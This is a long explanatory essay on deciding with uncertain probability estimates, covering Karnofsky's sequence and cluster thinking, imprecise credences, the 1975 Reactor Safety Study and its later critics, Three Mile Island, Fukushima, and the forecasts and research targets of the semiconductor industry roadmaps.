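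Despite this criticism, the breakdown still has one use. If the second term is much larger than the first, another calculation within the same theory is worth very little, and an independent search for mistakes is worth more. This holds even if both of the speaker's guesses are ten times too high, as long as the first term is still much smaller.

Writing down the two numbers exposed an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's attitude, which he admits. A lottery with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider does, yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He does not try to resolve the inconsistency, because changing one belief to match another makes them agree without making either more accurate.

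Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. MichaelA (2020), in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, quotes Jason Schukraft, a researcher who declined to publish his probabilities that various invertebrates are sentient. So few serious estimates existed that Schukraft expected readers to seize on his and ignore the surrounding discussion. MichaelA finds this a persuasive reason not to publish a number, but a less persuasive reason not to use one privately. The trustees could reduce anchoring among themselves by writing down their guesses before anyone speaks.

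MichaelA also considers the complaint that a number makes a question look settled and so discourages further study. He points out that analysts can state a wide range, and that they need explicit probabilities to calculate the value of information. He concedes that people may still fix on the middle of the range, but it isn't clear that they would be less overconfident without a number.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit in the calculation

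Some people know more than they can put into words. MichaelA retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire crew fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the living-room floor collapsed just as they were leaving. The fire was in a basement they didn't know about. The lieutenant credited extrasensory perception, but in Klein's interview he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. If he had calculated the risk from a list of factors, he would probably have left out how quiet the room was.

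Daniel Kahneman and Klein identified two conditions under which people can develop such intuition. The environment must contain stable relationships between cues and later events, and people must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters meet both conditions, but people choosing research programmes against rare disasters meet neither. The trustees may never see a severe solar storm, and if they do, they will have little to compare it with. Kahneman and Klein also found that people's confidence in their intuition is an unreliable guide to its accuracy, so a strong feeling about storms is poor evidence.

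The trustees may still have useful intuitions about other parts of the decision. Over twenty years they might have met hundreds of scientists and seen which ones finished their projects. Karnofsky gives the example of a funder who backs a sharp, hard-working person without any idea what the person will end up doing. He also imagines an organisation with a carefully reasoned plan to give each employee two bosses. An experienced manager may expect trouble because successful organisations rarely work that way, even if the manager can't predict what will go wrong. Karnofsky thinks explicit probabilities have sometimes led him and others to give such views too little weight.

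Other things are hard to count even though people can describe them well. MichaelA imagines a donor, Alice, choosing between a charity that gives cash to very poor people and one that campaigns for policies to prevent suicides by pesticide. The effects of cash are much easier to measure, so Alice might leave the campaign out of her calculation and then forget to consider it. Supporters of numbers reply that leaving something out gives it a value of zero, which is almost certainly a worse estimate than a rough guess. GiveWell did build a cost-effectiveness model of the pesticide charity.

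This reply works when the analyst knows that something is missing. If the trustees know that a blackout would damage trust in government but have no figure for it, they can try several and see whether the ranking changes, but they can't do that for an effect nobody has thought of.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's own answer to missing factors is to limit how much any uncertain calculation can influence a decision. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he distinguishes two ways of using the same evidence. Sequence thinking puts a best guess for every factor into one model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one favours, and gives more weight to the more robust perspectives, meaning those whose conclusions would probably still hold after more information and thought.

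His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar and then applies discounts. They halve the vaccine estimate for possible errors in costs and evidence and halve it again for doubts about the organisation, leaving a quarter. They cut the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record, leaving one part in 8,000.

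Even after these discounts, the space charity ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. An estimate that counts all the people who might live on other planets could easily exceed that. A cluster thinker treats the space calculation as one uncertain point in that charity's favour, and prefers the vaccine charity because it has a good and fairly reliable cost estimate, a stronger organisation, expert support and a better record.

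With a fixed error, shrinkage still gives a claim of a 100,000-fold advantage more influence than a claim of a tenfold one, whereas cluster thinking gives both claims the same weight if both are highly uncertain.

Karnofsky's main argument for the cap is that a single bad input can ruin a long calculation. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which is freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson lists ten conditions and gives each a probability of between 50% and 80%. If all ten are at 65%, the chance of success is about 1.3%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. A condition that Hanson forgot could lower the chance just as much. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one outlier dominate.

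He concedes that the cap can give strange results. It might give equal weight to the claim that one charity is better organised and the claim that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. If the second claim is true, ignoring its size is a huge mistake. Cluster thinking is also difficult to check, because nobody writes down the weights. A trustee who already prefers wheat can decide that the perspectives favouring wheat are the robust ones, and the other trustees can't point to an error.

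For these reasons Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to find and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He also has the impression, not based on a study, that people who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable beliefs and improve less. MichaelA suggests that a funder could get some of the protection that several perspectives offer by building several explicit models with different assumptions, or by asking different people to fill in the same model. This would make the weights visible, but the models might all omit the same thing.

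### When the evidence supports only a range

Some philosophers argue for imprecise credences, which are ranges of probability with no favoured point inside them, rather than the single numbers assumed so far. Suppose the trustees' evidence supports only the claim that the chance of a severe solar storm is between 1% and 50%. The ordinary midpoint is 25.5%, which gives the storm programme an expected value of 51,000 healthy years and puts it ahead of wheat at 30,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 7%, which gives 14,000 and puts wheat ahead. Nothing the trustees know about storms favours one midpoint over the other, so where they spend $10 million would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

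The trustees can still compare whole ranges, as with Sunstein's regulation. The storm programme is worth between 2,000 and 100,000 healthy years, so it ranks above the algae programme, which is worth 800, but it can't be ranked against the wheat programme.

Critics reply that the trustees must still choose between wheat and the storm, and that their choice will imply a chance above or below 15%. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that people can choose for reasons other than an estimate of the total benefit. The trustees might fund wheat because they feel a particular duty to poor farmers, or because another moral view they take seriously favours it. An observer could describe them as believing that the chance of a storm is below 15%, but they would have no such belief, and their choice would not be evidence about storms. The consistency theorems show that some set of probabilities fits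 a consistent person's choices, but not that the person's evidence supports those probabilities.

A second criticism uses two bets. The first pays $20 if there is no storm and loses $80 if there is one. The second pays $90 if there is a storm and loses $10 if there isn't. Each is favourable at some probabilities between 1% and 50% and unfavourable at others, so a person with the imprecise credence may refuse both. Together they pay $10 whatever happens, so refusing both gives up a certain gain. A person with any single credence would accept at least one, since the first is favourable below 20% and the second above 10%.

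The defender can treat the two bets as a package, which is worth $10 at every probability in the range. This works well if both bets are offered together, but it is harder to apply if the second is offered unexpectedly a year later.

The ends of the range are also judgements. If somebody persuades the trustees that the lower limit should be 0.3%, the storm programme's minimum falls to 600, and it no longer clearly beats the algae. Using a range therefore still leaves arbitrary numbers in the decision, but it stops the trustees from treating an arbitrary midpoint as a reason to prefer the storm to wheat. I expect this mistake is common when a table has room for only one figure per box.

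### One number under two sets of norms

People can also misunderstand a number because they make different assumptions about what it includes. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and forecasting, describes two sets of norms in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model implies, while under Knightian norms they first adjust for the chance that the model has flaws or gaps they can't identify.

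For example, an engineer's model might give a 90% chance that a severe storm would keep the grid down for months. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is sound, and she would put the chance of a long blackout at 10% if it isn't. She would report 90% under inside-view norms and 50%, the average of the two estimates, under Knightian norms. A trustee who follows Knightian norms and hears "90%" will conclude that she is almost certain her model is sound, and may stop listening before she explains how transformers fail.

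In arguments about the risk of catastrophe from AI, Ngo saw one side state a very high probability and the other object that nobody could predict the future so well. He recommends describing the model first, for example by saying that one sees very few ways for things to go well. He adds that anyone who does give a figure should say whether it allows for unknown flaws in the model. He suggests that the clearest format gives one percentage for the claim being true, one for it being false and one for the uncertainty that the model can't capture.

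Some readers doubted that better wording would settle much of the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about how large the allowance for error should be. Another pointed out that this allowance doesn't always make a forecast much less alarming. If the engineer's fallback estimate were 80% instead of 10%, she would report 85% under Knightian norms, only slightly less than her model's 90%.

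### How far a forecasting record carries over

Forecasters' records on near-term political questions are some of the best evidence that judgement can produce useful probabilities. The Violet Hour accepts that groups of forecasters do reasonably well up to about a year ahead, and would happily rely on them for questions such as whether two countries will go to war. The evidence for longer periods is weaker. The Violet Hour also cites earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that forecasts by political scientists and economists were of limited use.

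The Violet Hour argues that before extending a good short-range forecasting record to distant events, we should know why the forecasters succeed and whether the same causes will operate later. The leaders who start a war next year will probably have motives like those of earlier leaders, so understanding past wars helps a forecaster. A forecaster estimating the chance of a new kind of disaster may have no comparable cases to learn from. Forecasters who are well calibrated on elections can avoid overconfidence about elections, and are perhaps careful in general, but they may still overlook the ways an unfamiliar technology could fail.

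Even from a long record, a funder can't learn much about how accurate a forecaster is at very low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 3%. There is a 19% chance that at most one of them happens, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated. The funder would then miss a threefold error, as large as the foundation's original gap between wheat and the storm. For disasters that could happen at most once, nobody will ever have 100 outcomes to count, so the funder has to judge the forecaster's reasoning about the mechanism instead.

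## The 1975 reactor safety study and the ranking of safety issues

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a nuclear reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. As the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts, the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

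In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study to replace the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it with Saul Levine of the AEC. By the time they finished in October 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over regulation, so the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

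Rasmussen's team could not estimate how often reactor fuel would melt from experience alone. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which, at 95% confidence, rules out only melting rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year.

### Event trees and fault trees

The team split the accident into smaller failures, many of which had happened often enough to count. An event tree starts with one initial failure and traces what happens next if each safety system works or fails. The team's simplified tree for a large pipe break has four yes-or-no questions, in this order: whether the plant still has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that trap radioactivity work, and whether the containment holds. The answers give 16 possible sequences. The analyst deletes about half of these as impossible, because none of the other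 systems can run without electricity.

Each branch needs a probability, and a fault tree supplies it by working backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In the team's own illustration, the safety equipment needs both alternating current, which provides the energy, and direct current, which runs the controls. Losing either one disables the equipment. If each has a failure probability of 0.001, the total is very nearly

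0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. Illustrative values of 0.02 for the grid and 0.05 for the diesels give 0.001. The analyst keeps breaking failures into their causes until every branch ends in something with a failure record, such as a pump, a valve or an operator's mistake. Rasmussen's team took most of these records from other industries, including chemical works and coal-fired power stations.

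The team then combined the two trees. They put the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Multiplying this by the 0.002 probability of lost power gives the sequence a probability of 2 in 10 million per year. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that melt the core gives the total probability of a core melt.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 0.001 chance of a common-cause failure, such as a single flood that takes out both the grid connection and the diesels. The probability of losing alternating current then rises from 0.001 to 0.002, which makes the whole sequence more likely. Rasmussen's team considered common-cause failures the most uncertain part of their work, and noted that earlier analysts of engineered systems had usually estimated failure rates far below the actual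 rates.

The component data were also poor. Most failure rates had an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. The team repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to see how much the totals varied, and concluded that the results were good enough to use. They argued that for probabilities this small, even a tenfold error often barely changes the conclusion.

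| Event | Chance per reactor per year |
| --- | --- |
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the worst case | about 1 in a billion |

The team estimated that the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, the figures imply that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt and a 1 in a million chance of an accident killing 1,000 people. They pointed out that a meteor is about as likely to kill 1,000 people in an American city.

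### The Lewis review

The comparison with meteors was in the executive summary, the part most people read. Some AEC officials had wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to an NRC history, and the summary presented the low probabilities as more certain than the data justified. After Congressman Morris Udall complained, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, including critics and defenders of the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group.

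Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated" and that a factor of five was too small, but they offered no replacement.

Their most striking example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance of three failures is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affects all the rods, it is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these two figures as bounds and took their geometric mean, 1 in a billion. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness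 of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred to discard the lower bound as absurd and report bounds alone.

The study's figures were medians and, as with the solar storm, a wider range puts the mean further above the median. With 90% bounds a factor of five above and below the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median, and with a factor of 20 it is about five times. Some readers mistook the medians for means and thought the study's estimate of the risk was lower than it was.

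The reviewers also objected that the executive summary failed to convey the full consequences of an accident. Its main graphs compared reactors with fires, dam failures and air crashes by counting only deaths soon after the event. For an accident with a 1 in a million chance, the study's own figures imply fewer than ten such deaths, but they also include 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. At that rate, there would be about 5,100 cancers in thirty years.

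Despite all this, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They thought its best use was deciding which parts of a reactor deserved attention. The study had already exposed a weakness in the check valves that separate the high-pressure cooling system from a low-pressure one. If two valves in a row failed, water at 2,250 pounds per square inch would burst pipes designed for 600, and radioactivity could escape outside the containment. The problem was clearly worth fixing even without an accurate probability, and by the time of the review engineers had dealt with it in the affected reactors.

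The NRC had been slower to act on the study's broader ranking. These are the estimates for one of its two main reactor types, the pressurised water reactor:

| Initial failure | Chance per reactor per year | Core melts per million reactor-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe break wider than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Break of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
| Break of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
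| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

The smallest breaks were the most dangerous because they were ten times as common as the large ones and the emergency cooling was not much more reliable against them. Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were paying enough attention to small breaks, human error or "transients" (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down).

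The nuclear industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), was less worried about the absolute numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* says the study could have understated risk by a factor of less than four at most, but more likely overstated it. Some of the study's assumptions were pessimistic. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising, although operators had improvised successfully during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues knew about such assumptions but saw no way to weigh them against the optimistic errors.

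### Ten weeks before Three Mile Island

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It allowed staff to compare accident sequences that were similar enough for gaps in the data not to spoil the comparison. They could estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability only if they had adequate data and either quantified the uncertainty or made the analysis deliberately cautious.

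On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then stuck, letting cooling water escape much as it would through a small pipe break. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error, the three things that Lewis and colleagues had said the NRC was neglecting. The study had seemed to have no future after January, but according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), "a major reactor accident" rescued it.

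One accident is modest evidence for a ranking. The study estimated that the smallest breaks would melt a core about seven times as often as the largest ones. Compared with the reverse view, that the largest breaks melt a core seven times as often, one small-break accident would shift the odds towards the study by a factor of about seven. That is a good reason to move money into research on small breaks, but it can't confirm the ratio of seven.

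The study's error bands, roughly a factor of three for the smallest breaks and ten for the largest, also leave some doubt about the ranking. If these are independent 90% limits, there is about an 11% chance that large breaks are really the greater danger. If the bands should be twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, as the reviewers' criticism makes plausible, the chance is about 27%. Small breaks would still deserve priority, but the NRC would have been unwise to stop studying large ones.

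The study's absolute figure for core melts, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, did less well. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 500 reactor-years, roughly the American experience by then, is only 2.5%. At the top of the study's error range, 1 in 4,000, the chance is about 12%. An accident this early suggests that the true rate was higher than the study's central figure, though it doesn't refute either rate. The comparison is imperfect because the study's event trees had no category for a partial core melt.

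### From accident sequences to a list of priorities

The January instructions told staff to give special attention to using risk assessment for research priorities and for generic safety issues, which are safety problems shared by many reactors. The NRC later did this systematically in a report called NUREG-0933. For each issue, staff estimated how much radiation exposure a solution would prevent, in person-rem, and what it would cost. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, so 10,000 people receiving a tenth of a rem each add up to 1,000 person-rem. Dividing the dose prevented by the cost gives the ratio

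priority ratio = person-rem avoided / cost in millions of dollars.

Staff used the results to sort the issues into classes running from high priority through medium and low to drop.

The study's figures for pipe breaks show how the calculation works. Suppose that one improvement would halve the core melts caused by the smallest breaks, and another would halve those caused by the largest. Each would cost $10 million for 100 reactors with 25 years left to run, or 2,500 reactor-years. The melt rates come from the study, but the cost, the halving and the dose of 1 million person-rem per melt are assumptions for illustration.

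| Step | Smallest breaks | Largest breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core melts per million reactor-years | 20 | 3 |
| Melts avoided in 2,500 reactor-years | 0.025 | 0.00375 |
| Person-rem avoided | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Person-rem avoided per $1 million | 2,500 | 375 |

If a core melt would expose the public to only a tenth of the assumed dose, the ratios fall to 250 and 37.5. The order of the two issues stays the same because the error changes both ratios by the same factor.

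Errors matter more when the issues are sorted into classes. If "high" began at 1,000 person-rem per million dollars, the same tenfold error would move the small breaks out of that class. The line between "low" and "drop" also depends on an absolute number, and it determines whether anybody works on an issue at all. Fixed thresholds therefore require the kind of accuracy that Lewis and colleagues said the study lacked.

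### Errors that change the order

Common-cause failures can distort even a relative ranking, because they affect some systems much more than others. Suppose one safety function depends on a single valve that fails once in 1,000 demands. Another depends on two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands, so the valve looks ten times as urgent. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, both fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the two functions are about equally urgent. Analysts who overlook common causes will therefore tend to give too low a priority to systems with backups.

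Omitted causes are worse, since an accident missing from the tree gets a probability of zero. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete but disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that missing sequences would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, and pointed out that nobody had found an important new one since 1975. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that the risk of a melt was far below the limit set by experience. None of them was convinced by the study's claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

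The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has made similar complaints about later risk studies of individual plants. It says these studies assume that ageing does no damage and that reactor vessels cannot fail, although a vessel that was becoming brittle forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. It also says they assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do.

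The 1975 figures give some idea of how much each objection could matter. Rasmussen's team put the chance of vessel rupture at 1 in 10 million per year and calculated that it would have to be at least 100 times as likely to affect the results much. Lewis and colleagues had singled out this estimate as having no experience behind it, so an error of that size is conceivable. A much smaller error in the estimates of human error would matter. Human error already dominated some of the most important sequences, because operators had to switch the emergency cooling to recirculating water by hand after a pipe break. If they fail at this three times as often as the analysts assume, those sequences become roughly three times as likely.

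In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. The earthquake had caused both branches of the fault tree for alternating current to fail. If three particular reactors each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a year, the chance that all three melt in the same year is 1 in 8 trillion. The real chance at a site exposed to tsunamis is the chance of a wave high enough to flood the generators. Rasmussen's team had considered floods and tidal waves, and expected them to add little to the risk.

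After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended that American plants re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards. The agency kept using probabilistic risk assessment. In November 2011, eight months after the accident, its own history called the 1975 study the "granddaddy" of all such assessments. The NRC describes its current practice as "risk-informed", meaning that staff combine calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

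## The semiconductor roadmap and other timetables set as targets

A date for a new technology can affect the technology's development, because the people who read the date may be the ones doing the building. Rasmussen's estimate of how often reactor cores melt had no such direct effect on the pipes and pumps it described. The same date can be both a forecast of when something will happen and a target that people try to meet. If chipmakers publish the year they will need a new kind of lens, and lens makers start work as a result, the date has directed research even if it was a poor forecast.

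The semiconductor industry used such dates for more than twenty years. To make chips with smaller parts, a manufacturer needs new light sources, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software at the same time, mostly from different suppliers. A supplier that finishes three years before the others will have few customers, and one that finishes a year late may lose the market. Each supplier therefore needs to know which date the others are working towards.

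### Who wrote the roadmaps

*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) traces the first industry-wide timetables to workshops in 1987 and 1988. About 20 planners from American chipmakers led the workshops to plan SEMATECH, a research consortium of the industry and the US government. In 1991 a federal advisory committee co-sponsored a more ambitious plan called MicroTech 2000. It aimed for features 0.12 micrometres (120 nanometres, or nm) wide by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it was worth the cost.

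The committee then handed the work to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Gordon Moore of Intel chaired a three-day workshop in Texas in November 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government agreed on a 15-year roadmap. They based the dates largely on Moore's law, his observation that the number of components on a chip multiplies at a steady rate. When the association updated the roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that the rate could last another 15 years. Nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the coordinating group kept the existing one.

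A third edition followed in 1997. Trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its committee published a full revision every odd-numbered year until 2013, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*. The American version had cost about $1 million a year to produce. The world industry expected sales of more than $135 billion in 1995, so even a tiny improvement in how it spent its research money would have covered that cost.

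### From one date to a table of requirements

A small committee began each edition with a summary table. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), each column is the year in which a manufacturer would first ship a generation of chips from a site making more than 10,000 units. Anyone could therefore check the date later. These are some of the entries for two of the years:

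| Characteristic | 1997 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest spacing in memory chips (half-pitch) | 250 nm | 100 nm |
| Length of a processor's transistor gates | 200 nm | 70 nm |
| Transistors on a processor | 11 million | 200 million |
| Layers of wiring | 6 | 7–8 |
| Fastest clock within one part of a chip | 750 MHz | 3,500 MHz |
| Package cost per pin | 1.4–2.8 cents | 0.9–1.75 cents |

Eleven working groups then worked out what each column required. Seven covered stages of making a chip, such as lithography (printing the pattern with light), and four covered shared problems such as measurement. For the 2006 column, the lithography group had to find a way to print lines 100 nm wide. Manufacturers were counting on light with a wavelength of 193 nm, but the association expected it to print lines no narrower than about 100 nm, and no lens material was transparent at much shorter wavelengths.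 The groups also had cost limits. In 1992 the planners had allotted lithography 35% of the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, and measurement 5%.

Each group also judged whether the industry would meet its requirements on time at the current level of research. In the ITRS tables, white meant that manufacturers already had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of a manufacturable one. Engineers called a red entry a "red brick". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) also defined a red brick as anything that required billions of dollars of research and development.

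The colours were useful because one missing technology can delay a generation of chips. Suppose a generation needs eight technologies, of which seven each have a 98% chance of being ready on time and the eighth has a 50% chance. If the chances are independent, there is a 43% chance that all eight will be ready on time. Raising the eighth technology's chance to 90% increases this to 78%, whereas making one of the others certain increases it only to 44%. A funder would still have to estimate the cost of raising the eighth technology's chance, because the colours don't show it.

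The association described the roadmap as a list of needs, "not solutions", and used numbers partly to separate needs from solutions. It was particularly concerned about the amount of red in the 1997 edition. By 1999, the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest was describing a "red-box wall" that started beyond the 100 nm generation.

### From a requirement to funded research

The clearest link between a requirement and a research programme dates from the workshops of 1987 and 1988, before the colour codes. Chips were about to need more than two layers of metal wiring. Each layer leaves bumps in the insulation above it, and a lithography machine can't focus a fine pattern on a bumpy surface. The planners therefore listed a flat insulating layer as a requirement for the 500 nm generation. According to Spencer and Seidel, this led SEMATECH to concentrate on chemical-mechanical planarization, in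 which a machine polishes the wafer flat with a chemical slurry. The method later became standard in the industry.

The 1992 roadmap also changed what SEMATECH funded. The working groups concluded that the industry was investing too little in chip design, testing, packaging and computer modelling compared with manufacturing. In response, SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in those areas in 1993.

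The gate insulator, a thin layer that separates a transistor's control electrode from the silicon beneath it, was one of the problems without a ready solution in 1997. As transistors shrink, the layer has to become thinner to keep the same control over the current. Manufacturers made it from silicon dioxide, but at about 2 nm and below, too many electrons tunnel straight through. The association called for a material with a higher dielectric constant, k, because the gate's capacitance per unit area is proportional to

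k / thickness.

Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. A material with a k of 20 can be about five times as thick and give the same capacitance, and the extra thickness blocks most of the tunnelling.

The association, equipment suppliers and the Department of Defense set up university "Focus Centers" to work on the hardest problems expected soon after 2000. Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007. The roadmap had identified the need ten years earlier, but it is hard to say how much this sped up the solution, because Intel and its competitors were also paying for their own research and would have noticed the leaking electrons without a roadmap.

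### Ahead on size, behind on speed

The successive plans gave these dates for each feature size:

| Feature size | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | 1992 edition | 1994 edition | 1997 edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 120–130 nm | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 | 2003 |
| 100 nm | – | 2007 | 2007 | 2006 |

Manufacturers shipped 250 nm chips in 1997, a year before the date in the 1992 and 1994 editions of the roadmap, and 180 nm chips in 1999, two years early. The 1997 edition gave 2012 as the date for 50 nm memory chips, but memory makers were already below 50 nm by 2009.

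The Semiconductor Industry Association knew that its dates kept moving earlier because leading companies treated them as targets to beat. A company that only kept to the schedule would fall behind its competitors. The association expected many of the 1997 figures to be obsolete within two or three years, and regarded this as a measure of success.

Some of the roadmap's expectations about methods were wrong even when chipmakers reached the feature sizes early. It listed X-rays, electron beams and extreme ultraviolet light as possible replacements for conventional lithography at around 100 nm. Chipmakers instead kept using 193 nm light for features far smaller than that, by putting water between the lens and the wafer and printing a layer in several exposures. They didn't use extreme ultraviolet light in mass production until about 2019. The 1997 edition also projected 450 mm wafers by 2009,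 but the industry still uses 300 mm ones.

The biggest failure was clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The 1997 edition has one projection for signals within a small part of a chip and another for signals that cross the whole chip. Intel's desktop processors give a rough comparison:

| Year | Projected local clock (GHz) | Projected across-chip clock (GHz) | Intel's fastest desktop processors (GHz, approximate) |
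| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 2006 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 2009 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 2012 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Intel's clock speeds were ahead of both projections in 2003 but then stopped rising. Even IBM's unusually fast 2012 mainframe processor ran at 5.5 GHz, little more than half the projected local speed.

The roadmap's 2001 forecast of processor frequency in 2010 was less accurate than its 1997 forecast. Kahng reported that the 2001 edition had frequency doubling about every three years until 2010. From 2 GHz in 2001, that would mean 16 GHz in 2010. The 1997 edition's local clock implied about 7 GHz for 2010, which was also too high but much closer. The planners in 2001 had just seen several years of unusually fast growth and projected that it would continue, but it ended shortly afterward.

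The cause was mainly heat. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

The 1997 edition assumed that supply voltages would eventually fall to 0.5 volts. Engineers found that lowering the voltage much below 1 volt made transistors either slow or leaky, and processors in 2012 still ran at about 1 volt. With the same capacitance, a chip running at 10 GHz and 0.5 volts uses as much switching power as one running at 2.5 GHz and 1 volt, so the missed voltage target accounts for most of the shortfall in speed. The processors ran cooler than they would have at 10 GHz, but extra performance had to come from several cores working in parallel, and programmers had to rewrite much of their software to use them.

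The last edition of the ITRS came out in 2016. By then only four companies were making the most advanced chips, down from about twenty at the start of the century. They could deal directly with their suppliers and had less reason to share plans with each other. Chipmakers' needs had also diverged, because phones, data centres and car sensors require different improvements. The American association then set research priorities separately, and the engineering society IEEE started a successor roadmap.

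### How much was self-fulfilling?

Schaller (1996) noted that some people called Moore's law a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The roadmap could fulfil itself because SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan and the US government used it to help set funding priorities. Some people worked on both the roadmap's dates and the research. For example, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments was the US delegate to the international roadmap committee and was active in two research consortia, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

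The long-term trend is poor evidence of the roadmap's influence, since chips had been improving at a similar rate for decades before 1992. The acceleration of the late 1990s is slightly better evidence. Feature sizes shrank by about 15.5% a year between 1995 and 1999, compared with a long-run average of about 10.5%. But demand for chips was growing very rapidly in those years, and the association itself attributed the acceleration to that demand.

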